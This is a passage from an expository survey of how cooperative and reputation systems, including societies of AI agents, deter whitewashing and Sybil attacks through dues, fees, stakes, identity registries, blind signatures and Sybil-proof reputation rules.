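With a turnover of 0.1, a newcomer expects to lose about 1.05 units in its first period, compared with full cooperation. It later recovers half of this by collecting dues from others, leaving a net loss of about 0.53 units out of a possible 10. The net loss per player is close to half a unit whenever turnover is low. The society as a whole loses a lot from dues mainly when many players owe them.

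Dues take many forms outside the model. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who send goods to established buyers immediately but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. They also cite Kollock's 1998 account of online trading in Magic game cards, where a trader without a reputation has to send the card first and trust the other to reciprocate.

### Why other conventions do no better

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium gives a noticeably higher average payoff than dues when turnover is below 0.3, the population is large and mistakes are rare. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The result holds even though dues mean mistreating real newcomers who have done nothing wrong, which seems wasteful.

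In the proof, a player gains 1 unit by cheating. A newcomer will resist only if it expects to earn at least 1 unit more afterwards by keeping its name than by cheating and returning under a new one. Some gap between established players and newcomers is therefore unavoidable.

A large society can't reliably limit worse treatment of newcomers to the periods after someone has deliberately cheated. With 10,000 players and a 1% error rate, about 100 accidental defections occur each period, and the number commonly varies by ten or so in either direction. One deliberate defection makes almost no difference to the total, so a rule that treats newcomers according to last period's total gives an individual almost no reason to cooperate.

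Dues that go to established players create the gap with the least loss to the society. When an established player defects against a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 units but the established player gains 1, so the society loses only 1. When two newcomers defect against each other, they lose 2 units between them and nobody gains. This counts against the common advice to let newcomers start with low-stakes dealings, because the value they forgo goes to nobody.

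The theorem depends on players making many mistakes in total, even if each player rarely makes one. Twenty programs that each err once in a thousand moves would together make a mistake about once every 50 periods. Temporary collective punishment could work at that rate, and the society might be able to trust newcomers most of the time. The theorem is therefore a better guide to a society with thousands of agents than to one with twenty, and simulations are often that small.

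### When the record is incomplete

Dues cause little loss in Friedman and Resnick's model partly because a player owes them only as a newcomer, and afterwards everyone can see the player's record. Feldman and Chuang studied a population whose members had less information and found a much larger loss.

In each round of the model, one member of a random pair can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*. Players get a good score for helping and a bad score for refusing. Most players are "discriminators", who help partners with good scores, refuse partners with bad ones and help strangers with probability *p*. Partners know a discriminator's score only some of the time, and otherwise treat the discriminator as a stranger. The remaining players are whitewashers, who never help and always appear as strangers.

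If good and bad scores are equally common at the start, discriminators must help strangers less than half the time to out-earn whitewashers, and the limit can be much lower. Suppose that the helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 3, that a generation lasts ten rounds on average, and that partners know a discriminator's score nine times in ten. Feldman and Chuang's formulas then give a limit of about 22% if discriminators make up 90% of the population, and about 8% if they make up half. The limit also depends on the starting scores. Whitewashers always win if everyone begins with a bad score, but if everyone begins with a good one, discriminators can sometimes help more than half of all strangers and still come out ahead.

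This caution still lowers the average payoff after the last whitewasher has gone. The payoff is then ½*p*(*b* − *c*), which in the example is 0.22 units a round, against 1 unit if everyone always helped. A society of honest players would therefore lose more than three-quarters of the possible benefit. By contrast, Friedman and Resnick's society loses 5% to dues at a turnover of 0.1.

Much of the difference comes from the scoring rule. A discriminator who sensibly refuses to help a stranger gets a bad score, and others then refuse to help the discriminator. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a player who defects against a newcomer to collect dues stays in good standing because the convention calls for it. A designer who wants newcomers to pay dues should therefore record both an agent's refusals to cooperate and the reasons for them.

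### Turnover and adaptive treatment of strangers

Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, used another model to study the harm from newcomer penalties. Its users vary in generosity, and each decides whether to contribute by comparing its generosity with the current cost of contributing. In this model, penalising all newcomers significantly degraded the system's performance only when turnover was high. The two models have little in common beyond free names, so their agreement on turnover is reassuring.

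A fixed penalty is still wasteful when nobody is whitewashing. In simulations published a few months earlier, Feldman and colleagues tried an adaptive policy, in which a player helps a stranger with a probability equal to the number of services strangers have recently provided divided by the number they have consumed. Players store only this ratio, *r*, and treat it as a summary of the last ten services. If strangers have been giving as much as they take, *r* is 1 and players help every stranger. If the next three strangers each take a service and give nothing, *r* falls to 0.83, then 0.70 and then 0.60. After ten such strangers it is 0.24. Five services from strangers would then bring it back almost to 1.

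The simulations had 100 players exchanging files. A player gained 7 points for receiving a file and lost 1 for providing one, so the best possible average was 6 points a round. At the start, a third of the players always helped, a third never helped, and a third helped others according to how generous those others had been. Those who never helped changed their names after every transaction. Players could switch to strategies that seemed to be earning more.

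When the third group always helped strangers, cooperation collapsed. When they always refused, cooperation survived if players shared their records, but not if each player knew only about its own dealings. With only private records, two honest players would refuse each other at their first meeting, and neither could ever earn the other's trust. The adaptive policy worked with either kind of record. With shared records, it did as well as refusing all strangers until about 10% of the population left after every round, at which point refusing did slightly better.

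These results are consistent with Friedman and Resnick's theorem, which concerns players who take any profitable opportunity, whereas players in the simulations switched strategies gradually. If strangers behave well and everyone helps them, a single whitewasher in a large population can exploit that generosity without changing the ratio much. If enough players did the same, the ratio would fall again. An adaptive policy probably helps most where whitewashing comes in waves or where agents are slow to discover it.

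Feldman and Chuang, in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, recommend adaptive policies for a similar reason, to avoid the social harm of unnecessary penalties. Gupta and Singh (2013), in *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network*, object that judging strangers by the conduct of recent strangers leaves a system more open to collusion. They instead propose adjusting a newcomer's starting reputation to the estimated amount of whitewashing.

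The estimate of whitewashing comes from counting arrivals and departures. If 30 nodes join part of a network, the network's general growth accounts for 10 of them, and 12 members with good reputations have left, then the other 8 arrivals are probably whitewashers. As the estimate rises, newcomers start with a lower reputation. The calculation assumes that members who leave with bad reputations come back. If discouraged newcomers leave for good and other newcomers take their places, the system would count the replacements as whitewashers and give the next arrivals an even lower starting reputation.

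Without such an adjustment, the starting reputation would have to be very low. Gupta and Singh consider a network with free identities, reputations from 0 to 1 and an average of 0.5. A cooperative member can eventually out-earn a whitewasher only if newcomers start at 0.036 or lower. In their example, a newcomer starting at 0.036 would receive about 10% of what it asked for, while a member of average reputation would receive about 62%.

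### Entry fees

A fee is a more direct form of dues. With a turnover of 0.1, a player who cheats gains 1 unit and has a 90% chance of staying long enough to need another name. A fee of 1.11 units therefore removes the profit from cheating, and established players can treat newcomers well from the start. If everyone cooperates, the average player earns 10 units over its stay, so this fee would discourage few of them.

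Friedman and Resnick consider sharing the fees among the players who took part in the previous period, so that honest players get their money back on average. They warn that the payouts might tempt players to stay after they have lost interest, and that those who expect to leave early would not recover the fee. Neither problem arises if the operator keeps the money or gives it to charity, but some players will then no longer find joining worth the fee. A time-consuming registration process also discourages cheats, but it wastes players' effort.

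The larger difficulty is that a fee hurts poor players more than rich ones. Friedman and Resnick imagine poor players who feel the whole fee and rich players who feel only 1% of it. For a rich cheat to feel a loss of 1 unit, the fee has to be 100 units, or about 111 allowing for the chance that the cheat leaves before it needs another name. A poor player's lifetime gain from joining is only 10, so any fee that deters rich cheats also excludes the poor. If the fee were 10, the most a poor player would pay, a rich cheat would feel a loss of only 0.1. Partly for this reason, Friedman and Resnick preferred a pseudonym that each person could obtain only once.

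In a simulation, the rich might be agents that have accumulated resources over many rounds. A fee that looked sufficient at the start could later become trivial to them, while newcomers would still find it expensive.

Feldman and Chuang calculated the fee that would protect tit-for-tat. In the usual notation, *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation and *w* is the probability of another round. Tit-for-tat resists players who cheat and change names every round only if an identity costs more than

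(*T* − *R*) / *w*.

The whitewasher gains an extra *T* − *R* each round but has to keep paying for names, while a tit-for-tat player pays once. If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and the chance of another round is 90%, the threshold is 2/0.9, or about 2.22 points. The table gives expected total payoffs against a tit-for-tat player.

| Cost of an identity | Whitewasher | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 |
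| 1 | 40 | 29 |
| 2 | 30 | 28 |
| 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 4 | 10 | 26 |

When a new name costs 3 points, the whitewasher loses to tit-for-tat, but a player determined to cheat still does better by changing names than by keeping a bad one. Changing names stops being worthwhile only when the cost exceeds 4 points, the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and for mutual defection. The cheat then keeps its name, and tit-for-tat can punish it as usual.

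Feldman and Chuang also asked whether tit-for-tat players could spread through a population of whitewashers while names are free. Isolated players could not, but a group could if its members met one another often enough. Suppose mutual defection earns 1 point, a cheated cooperator earns nothing, and the payoffs are otherwise the same. Players who always cooperate with strangers must then have more than a third of their encounters within the group. Letting trustworthy agents find one another may therefore help where the designer cannot charge for names.

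A fee may not need to reach these thresholds when people make the decisions. *Endogenous Reputation Formation* (Kamei, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Michigan in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a random partner each period. Players earned 25 points each when both cooperated, and a player who cheated a cooperator earned 30. In some versions, participants could keep a choice off their record by hiding their identification number before playing.

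When hiding was free and only a player's own partners could see its record, players hid 39.5% of the time, and cooperation was 31.9 percentage points lower than when they could not hide. When the whole group could see the records, players hid 30.0% of the time, and cooperation was 18.6 percentage points lower. Charging 2 points to hide reduced hiding to 3.3% in the first case and 2.9% in the second, and cooperation returned to about the same level as when players could not hide.

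The fee was too small to remove the temptation to cheat, since a participant who hid and cheated a cooperator still made 28 points, compared with 25 for cooperating. Kamei suggests that paying to hide made a player's intentions look worse, which would make partners more likely to defect. Players who hid in fact cooperated at most 12.5% of the time.

This is encouraging evidence for small fees, but the experiment's conditions favored them more than an open society would. The groups had no real newcomers, so an unidentified partner was always somebody who had chosen to hide. In an open society, a whitewasher who pays a registration fee looks the same as an honest newcomer who has paid it. The experiment also tested people, and software agents might respond more strictly to the payoffs.

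### Fees for twenty agents

In these models, the fee needed to deter whitewashing is a fairly small part of an honest member's earnings (1.11 units out of 10, or 2.22 points out of 30), because it only has to outweigh the profit from one act of cheating at a time. Deterring a Sybil attack requires a much larger fee, because an extra identity brings in money for as long as its owner keeps it.

If one of the twenty agents sharing 100 units adds a second name, it gains 4.52 units a round. An honest newcomer would receive 100/21, or 4.76 units. If the society charges every new name 4.52 units a round, just enough to remove the gain from a second name, the newcomer keeps 0.24 units, about 5% of its share.

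A one-off fee gives the same result. Over 50 rounds, a participant gains 226 units from a second name, and an honest newcomer earns 238. A fee of 226 units cancels the gain from the second name but leaves the newcomer with 12 units, and anyone who stays for 47 rounds or fewer loses by joining.

A fee high enough to deter attackers takes a larger fraction of the value of joining as the society grows. With *n* agents, it takes (*n* − 1)/*n* of that value, which is 95% for twenty agents and 99% for a hundred. The attacker and the newcomer both want one more share of the pool. The only difference is that the attacker's second name slightly reduces the share going to its first, and this reduction shrinks in larger societies. The designer cannot charge more for a second name than for a first without knowing who owns both.

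The charge has to be higher still if a majority can vote to change how the society divides the units. An agent with nineteen extra names could then give itself all 100. It would gain 95 units a round, or 5 for each extra name, so a charge of 4.52 would not stop it. A charge of 5 would, but an honest newcomer could not pay that out of a share of 4.76.

A waiting period works well against whitewashing but only delays attacks that use extra identities. Suppose that new names receive nothing for their first ten rounds. A banned cheat who returns under a new name loses 50 units, which is enough to deter any cheating worth less than that. But a second name still brings its owner 4.52 units in every later round, or 181 units by the end of a 50-round simulation. An honest newcomer loses about 48 units under the same rule.

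The same limitation applies to Friedman and Resnick's dues. Their players use one name at a time. If a player could run a second name alongside the first, the second would pay its dues and then earn as much as any other established player.

### Stakes as a reply

Stakes seem to solve much of this problem, because honest newcomers eventually get their money back, so the designer can set a high stake without taking most of what they earn. Friedman and Resnick mention the idea in a footnote, where they call it a bond. They note that a bond, unlike a plain fee, requires a central authority to decide who has broken the rules, and that many Internet users distrusted such authorities. The need for an authority matters less in a simulation, where the code that runs the society can hold the stakes and inspect every move.

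Stakes work especially well against whitewashing. The society only has to detect the cheating, not track the agent afterward, because the agent has already lost the deposit on its old name by the time it returns under a new one.

Poor agents may still struggle to join. To deter Friedman and Resnick's rich players, the stake would again have to be about 111 units. A poor player who could earn 1% a period by using that money elsewhere would give up about 11 units over an average stay of ten periods. Joining is worth only 10 units to that player, who would therefore stay out even if certain to get the stake back.

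Extra identities are harder to deter because they may never do anything that forfeits a stake. A seller who delivers honest goods through nine accounts breaks no rule about honest trading. The society would need a rule against holding several names and a way to catch those who break it. In the twenty-agent society, if the chance of catching a second name is 5% per round, the owner expects to collect 4.52 units a round for 20 rounds before losing the stake. To deter this, the stake must be at least 90 units, or about 19 rounds of an honest newcomer's income. With a 1% chance of detection, it must be at least 452 units.

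Detection errors also hurt honest agents. If the society wrongly convicts an honest newcomer in 1% of rounds, a stake of 90 units costs that newcomer an average of 0.9 units a round, almost a fifth of its income. Raising the stake to make up for poor detection makes each wrongful conviction more expensive.

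## The case for tying every identity to one accountable party

Fees are a poor defence against extra identities because the designer does not know who owns which name. One alternative guarantees each party a single name while keeping everyone anonymous. Another lets a party hold any number of names but records who is accountable for each. In both cases a cheat cannot return and pass as a newcomer, so the society can treat newcomers well from their first round.

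### Why a large network needs an authority

Both approaches need somebody to check who is asking for a name. In 2002 Douceur argued that the participants in a large network cannot do this themselves, even under favorable conditions. He assumed that every message reaches everybody within a fixed time, that nobody can block anyone else's messages, and that everyone has unbreakable cryptography. A participant can then use a secret key to prove that a name is its own, and others can recognize the same party when it returns, but one party may still hold several keys.

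Without an authority, a participant can test new names itself or let names it has already accepted vouch for them. A test must be a task that one party could not do for two names at once. Douceur suggests demanding a reply within a short time, making each name store a large block of random data, or setting a puzzle. In the puzzle, the tester picks a random number *y*, and each name must find values *x* and *z* such that a hash of *x*, *y* and *z* together ends in *n* zeros. A hash is a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that trial and error is the only way to get a particular result. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer always takes one calculation.

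Douceur proved that such tests have serious limits. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle is easy enough for a laptop, anyone with the computing power of a hundred laptops can get a hundred names. If the tester checks names at different times, the attacker can get any number of them, because it can finish one puzzle before starting the next. Storage tests partly avoid this, since the tester can keep asking for pieces of the data, but the data then fills most of each participant's disk.

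Vouching also creates weaknesses. If vouching by *q* accepted names is enough to admit a new one, then *q* dishonest participants can admit as many false names as they like. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can gain extra names by showing a different one to each group of *q*. With 19 honest participants and four vouches required, the attacker could get four names.

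The participants can keep false names out only if they all have nearly the same resources, they all test every name at the same moment across the whole system, and accepting a name requires more vouchers than there are dishonest or faulty participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system. A simulation of twenty agents on one machine might meet the first two, since its operator can give each agent the same computing budget and test them all together, but that operator is already a central authority.

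Many systems depend on an authority without naming one. For example, a storage system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those addresses. Douceur warned that a change made for unrelated reasons could remove the protection this provides, and cited a privacy feature proposed for IPv6, a newer version of the addressing system.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur did not explain how an authority should ensure that each party gets only one certificate. About half the papers it covers either recommended certification or described the problem without offering a solution.

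### One name for life

A year before Douceur's paper, Friedman and Resnick described a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier" that such an authority could issue. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one of these identifiers per "arena", a set of activities that share a reputation. The identifier is optional, and disposable names remain available.

In their model, players defect against anyone who uses a disposable name. They punish a cheat who has a once-in-a-lifetime name for only one period, as they would if all names were permanent, and the cheat can't escape this by posing as a newcomer. Players therefore choose the once-in-a-lifetime name voluntarily, because others won't cooperate with them otherwise.

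This restores full cooperation except for accidental mistakes. If turnover is below 0.3 and each move goes wrong with a probability ε below 0.1, the average payoff is at least 1 − 2ε. For example, if one move in a hundred goes wrong, the average payoff is at least 0.98. With dues and a turnover of 0.1, the average payoff was 0.947 even when mistakes were very rare.

The scheme also works when some players are rich and others are poor, unlike entry fees. Players who cheat are punished with a worse result in the game itself, so the punishment grows with what they stood to gain from cheating, and poor players pay nothing to join. All of this depends on the intermediary never giving anyone two names, which is an assumption of the model.

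### How to sign a name without seeing it

In the simplest version, the intermediary knows who has which name and promises not to tell. Friedman and Resnick reduce the need for this promise with a blind signature, a method of signing something without seeing it. In their analogy, the player writes a new name on a letter, puts it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with a real signature. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that the player has not asked before, and signs the sealed envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The player opens the envelope and shows the signed letter to other players.

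On a computer, multiplication by a secret random number replaces the envelope. This example uses RSA, a common signature system, with very small numbers. The intermediary publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 33. To sign a number, the intermediary raises it to the 7th power. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number.

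1. The player chooses 5 as a name and 2 as the secret random number. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7.
2. The intermediary checks who sent the request and that the sender has no name yet. It raises 7 to the 7th power and returns the remainder, 28.
3. The player divides 28 by the secret number 2 and gets 14, which is the intermediary's signature on the name 5.
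4. Another player checks it by calculating 14³, or 2,744. The remainder is 5, so the signature is valid.

The intermediary saw neither the 5 nor the 14. The 7 it received could also have hidden the name 2, with 26 as the random number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because with numbers this small anyone could work out the secret 7 from 33 and 3. In Friedman and Resnick's version, the name is also a public key, so its owner can sign later messages with the matching private key.

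The intermediary could still guess who has a name by noting who asked for one just before it first appeared. Players who worry about this can wait a random length of time before using their names.

### Connecting software agents to their owners

These schemes assume that the intermediary can recognise a person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that the usual methods, which rely on biometrics or social ties, do not work for AI agents, because an agent has no body and an operator can duplicate it for almost nothing. Recent proposals therefore identify a person or company and link agents to that party.

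*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme similar to the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The issuer checks applicants partly offline, for example through an in-person visit or a physical document, because AI systems cannot convincingly pass as people offline. The holder then shows a website that the credential is valid by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond that fact. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the holder, and nobody can match the pseudonyms across websites, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

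When a user misbehaves, the website bars their pseudonym, and the same credential cannot open another account there. However, the website's operator does not learn who the person is, and operators of other websites do not learn about the ban. The proposal therefore limits the number of identities without holding anyone accountable for damage. Adler and colleagues analysed the idea in general and called for pilot schemes.

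*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that traces agents but does not limit their number. Each ID belongs to one instance, roughly a single chat session with one user. It links to a description of the AI system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The deployer (the company that runs the system for users) assigns the ID, and websites use digital signatures to check that it is genuine.

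In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, an agent starts to spam discussion forums, which can block it and report its ID to the deployer, who can shut it down. In another, an agent starts several subagents to make scam calls, and the police follow the links from the callers to the original agent and its user. But a user who opens six sessions gets six valid IDs, and Chan and colleagues would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high. They had not tested the design and recommended limited experiments.

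*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ties each agent to its owner. An approved institution first verifies the owner, and a zero-knowledge proof passes on the result without revealing the owner's name. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, stores a record for the owner that lists their agents, and a record for each agent that includes hashes of its program and settings. The agent keeps a template of its owner's face locally. When a second agent wants to deal with it, the first agent has to prove that the owner's face matched the template, that its settings match the ledger, and that the registered program carried out its actions.

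After misconduct, investigators can trace an agent through the ledger to its owner's record, and the agent's history remains available even if the owner deregisters it. Lin and colleagues concentrated on tracing responsibility, and their tests measured costs and speed. Producing the proofs for the face check, the settings and a three-turn exchange took about 163 seconds on an ordinary computer. The other side needed 93 milliseconds to check the final proof, which covers the whole sequence. These figures suggest the system is practical for occasional important dealings, but they do not show how well it would resist an owner who tried to register twice.

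Three of the same researchers added penalties in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Each agent's owner has a stake, which the system destroys or freezes after proof of fraud. They simulated 100 agents, some of which earned a good reputation for writing code, then moved into security reviews and did bad work. New false identities joined the attack. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with EigenTrust, an older method that combines ratings from the whole network, and 3% of the time with the new system, under which the attackers lost money.

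The new system differed from EigenTrust in several ways, including separate reputations for each kind of work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of owner binding. The simulation also supplied the proof of fraud, so it did not test whether the identity system could produce it. The false-positive rate was 55%, which by the usual definition means the system wrongly flagged more than half of the innocent agents. Zhang, Ma and their colleagues say that real use would require better thresholds, appeals and human oversight.

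### An owner has to be unique too

Linking agents to owners gives one share per owner only if no owner can register twice. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving each human at most one root credential and linking every agent to its human in a way that is visible to other agents. A reputation system can then ignore endorsements between identities that belong to the same person. In the earlier example of one agent with four identities, the fourth identity's score would fall from +3 to 0.

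Companies make it harder to decide what counts as one party. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the registered user is the sales division of a laptop retailer. If every division may register separately, a company can get more shares by splitting into more divisions.

Linking an agent to its owner is only as reliable as the owner's ID. *AICID* (2026) proposes a registry of AI scientists in which a human operator must log in with an ORCID, an identifier for researchers. This gives each AI scientist a named operator, but anyone with an email address can open an ORCID account for free. An ORCID login may be enough for crediting authors, but probably not for distributing votes or money.

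Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that a central registrar suits agents poorly, because people can copy and retire them at machine speed on platforms that do not trust one another. They prefer names that agents generate from their own cryptographic keys. These names never clash, but the paper assumes that an attacker can register valid ones at negligible cost. Any limit on their number therefore has to come from another part of the design, which ties each agent's actions to a human for a limited time. *Toward Web 4.0* treats it as an unsolved problem to stop one operator from posing as many without relying on a single registrar.

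In October 2026, Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* reported that World had already launched tools for banks that combine biometric checks of people with verification of their AI agents.

### One share per owner among twenty agents

In the society of twenty agents that divide 100 units a round, this takes only a small change to the rules. The list of names gets a second column for the owner, and the code divides the units equally among owners instead of names. An agent with six names then receives 5 units, or 0.83 for each name, instead of the 24 it received before. Its six names also share one vote, so registering another name no longer benefits the agent or harms the others.

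The twenty-first owner keeps all 4.76 units it receives in its first round, whereas a fee high enough to deter second names left a newcomer with 0.24. A ban now applies to the owner, so an agent banned at the end of round 10 in a 50-round simulation loses 5 units in each of the remaining 40 rounds, or 200 units in total, even if it changes its name.

With an owner registry in place, the attacker's best move is to acquire a second owner. A false owner is worth as much as a false name was before, 4.52 units a round or 226 over 50 rounds, so the registry protects the society only if obtaining one costs more than that. The rules must also make use of the ownership records. Moltbook's database, which Wiz examined, connected agents to their owners, but the site set no limit on agents per owner.

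### Privacy and exclusion

A public record of who owns which agents can reveal a lot about the owners. In Lin and colleagues' system, the owner's legal name stays hidden, but anyone can look up which agents belong to the same owner, so a single leak of the owner's identity would link that person to all of them. Chan and colleagues warn that incident reports and timestamps could identify people, that governments could force deployers to reveal users, and that businesses might use the data to rank customers unfairly.

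Blind signatures and separate pseudonyms answer much of this objection but sacrifice some accountability. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys and wants a different name for each. With one name per arena, the trader can't have both if all online auctions form a single arena, but if each kind of auction is its own arena, a cheat shunned in one can start afresh in another. In a simulation, an arena would normally be the whole society, so this trade-off matters mostly on open networks.

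Under Friedman and Resnick's convention, everyone defects against people without credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers, so that someone without a tax number, for instance, could qualify in another way. But each issuer knows only about its own credentials. If the twenty-agent society accepted three issuers, an owner could collect a credential from each and receive 3/22 of the units, or 13.6 instead of 5. Accepting fewer issuers limits this but excludes more people.

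Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs use services under restrictions, such as a cap on the number of requests. They also suggest an automated service to provide IDs for people who run AI systems on their own computers and have no deployer to issue one. Restricted access works for a website, where limited use is better than none. It is harder to apply to a vote, because even a small vote for each unverified name adds up when one party can easily create many names.

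Permanent names also make mistakes more harmful. An agent that the society wrongly bans after round 10 loses 200 units. It would have lost only 50 and started again under free names with a ten-round waiting period. Friedman and Resnick's rule avoids this by punishing for only one period. Losing a secret key causes a similar problem. The blind signature prevents the intermediary from knowing which name to cancel. If it issues a replacement to someone who only pretended to lose the key, that person has two names.

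### The power of the registrar

Whoever issues the names can refuse them to opponents and create extra ones for friends. Friedman and Resnick accept that each arena needs a monopoly, because rival intermediaries would have to share their lists of who already had a name. They suggest auctioning the monopoly under a contract that fixes the fee and the time allowed for issuing a name, with regular audits. An auditor could not match blindly signed names to people but could compare the totals. If 21 names are in use and the intermediary has recorded only 20 people, at least one name is false.

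A blockchain only partly limits this power. It prevents anyone from quietly changing a record after registration, but in Lin and colleagues' system an institution still decides whether the owner is real. If that institution approves an invented owner, the blockchain will preserve the false record.

### Borrowed names and absent owners

Attackers can also use other people's real credentials. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend their true identities, and Chan and colleagues add that a borrower could permanently damage the lender's reputation. People who plan to take part themselves therefore have good reason to be cautious. But someone with no interest in the society has little reputation to lose there, and in the twenty-agent example, borrowing their credential is worth up to 226 units over 50 rounds. The attacker could offer them half of that and keep the rest.

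Borrowing from a current member is less harmful to the others because that member already has a share. If an agent pays another for its 5 units, the remaining eighteen still get 5 each. This does not hold for votes, because an agent that buys ten other votes controls 11 of the 20, even though the registry will correctly show eleven separate owners.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone with one of the site's 1.5 million exposed access tokens could have posted or deleted as the agent it belonged to. Even a perfect list of owners would then have led investigators to the victim rather than the thief. Lin and colleagues' face check is a reasonable defence against stolen keys, since a thief would also have to pass as the owner, but it cannot stop an owner who willingly lends an identity and completes the check for the borrower.

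Some owners will deny responsibility or never respond. Ramil and colleagues propose that owners cryptographically authorise their agents' actions in advance, which makes denial harder but does not make anyone pay. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer may ignore reports about a malfunctioning agent. A society can still punish an absent owner by banning it from future shares, and this is often sufficient. But if an owner steals 300 units in round 10 and the ban costs it only 200, the theft is profitable. If the society also confiscated a stake of more than 100 units, it would remove the profit without having to find the owner.

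### Simulators and open networks

Most of these difficulties arise because nobody on an open network can see who runs what. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) contrasts systems in which developers define every agent's role with networks where independent users deploy agents that find one another through public registries. A typical simulation belongs to the first kind. Its operator starts every agent and can record which agent asked for each new name, because every request goes through the operator's code, so the operator needs no certificates, face scans or vouchers.

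The operator can also keep this record private. Agents can then trade and argue under several names without revealing that the names belong together, while the code that counts votes and divides resources treats them as one. The record has to include agents that other agents start, since a subagent that registers for itself would otherwise look like a new owner. Whether a subagent should get its own share is a separate question. But if the simulation is meant to study an open network, the rules should not use the operator's knowledge, because a real network would not have it.

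An operator loses this advantage when it accepts outside programs. The organisers of the prisoner's dilemma tournaments ran every game but apparently never discovered that the student Constantin Ionescu did not exist.

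## The case for rules that extra identities cannot exploit

Fees and registries are meant to limit how many names one party can hold. A designer can also leave registration open and choose rules under which a second name gives its owner no advantage. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) argue for this approach in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*. Websites can stop one person from collecting thousands of accounts, such as by setting puzzles that are hard for computers or limiting accounts per internet address, but a handful of false names is often enough to change the result of a vote or an auction. Conitzer and Yokoo therefore accept that agents will use several names, and look for rules that give good results anyway. Researchers on auctions and voting call such a rule false-name-proof, which means the same as Sybil-proof.

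For some decisions, a rule that extra identities can't exploit is easy to find. Suppose the society of twenty agents divides its 100 units in proportion to work done instead of equally among names. An agent that does a twentieth of the work gets 5 units however many names it uses, because splitting the work does not increase it. But the society needs a measure of work that an agent can't inflate by having its names hire one another, and it has to accept that an agent unable to work gets nothing. For reputations, auctions and votes, it is harder to find a similar quantity that stays the same however many names an agent registers.

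### Reputation measured from a viewpoint

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a reputation system cannot be Sybil-proof if it treats all identities symmetrically. In a symmetric system, scores depend only on the pattern of dealings, so swapping two agents' names swaps their scores.

For example, say agents A, B and C are honest and M is an attacker. B has done 3 units of work for A and 3 for C, A has done 2 for B, and C and M have done nothing. If an agent's score is the total work that others report receiving from it, B has 6, A has 2, and C and M have 0. M then registers three names, A′, B′ and C′, and has them report the same dealings among themselves, which immediately gives B′ a score of 6.

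Another symmetric formula would not help, because the two groups have identical structures and any such formula has to rate B′ as highly as B. For example, giving less weight to reports from low-scoring agents would not separate B from B′, because A′ and C′ have the same scores as A and C.

The copy loses its value if A measures trust from its own position. A can, for example, treat the dealings as a network of pipes. If B has done 3 units of work for A, a pipe with a capacity of 3 runs from A to B. A's score for an agent is the largest amount that could flow from A to that agent, known as the maximum flow. B scores 3, while B′ scores 0 because no pipe leads from A to any of M's names.

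M can earn a score only by working for someone A trusts, directly or indirectly. If M does 2 units of work for B, a flow of 2 can reach M through B. M can register ten names and report that each has done 1,000 units of work for it, but any flow to them must pass through the link from B to M, which carries only 2, so none of them can score higher than M.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that this protects the ranking but not the total. Each of the ten names scores 2 when A measures it separately, so M and the ten names together hold 22 points for 2 units of real work. If A helps one agent at random from those with the highest score, and one honest rival also has 2 points, M gets the help eleven times in twelve. Kerr and Cohen's sellers exploited ties in the same way.

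The remedy is to make names with a common sponsor share a score. Suppose that each agent keeps its own score and the names it vouches for split an extra amount equal to half of it. M keeps its 2 points, its ten names get 0.1 each, and any names those ten vouch for share another 0.5. However many names M adds, the total cannot exceed 4, which is twice what M earned by working. Stannat and colleagues give general conditions under which an attacker's total score can't grow without limit unless the attacker does more real work.

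They acknowledge that this protection also disadvantages honest agents. If B introduces ten honest agents, those ten also have to share. Limiting scores also may not limit what an attacker actually gains. Personalised PageRank, which scores agents using random walks through the network, never gives a score above 1, but Stannat and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker with one extra name can still obtain vastly more work from others than it has done.

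Scores computed from one agent's viewpoint also don't help newcomers. C is honest but has done no work yet, so A scores it 0, the same as B′. The society loses its common list of reputations, because each agent has its own. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, considers full personalisation necessary for a Sybil-proof system. To have one public score, a society must adopt somebody's viewpoint for everyone, and whoever it chooses gains some of the power of a registrar.

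### Bidding under two names

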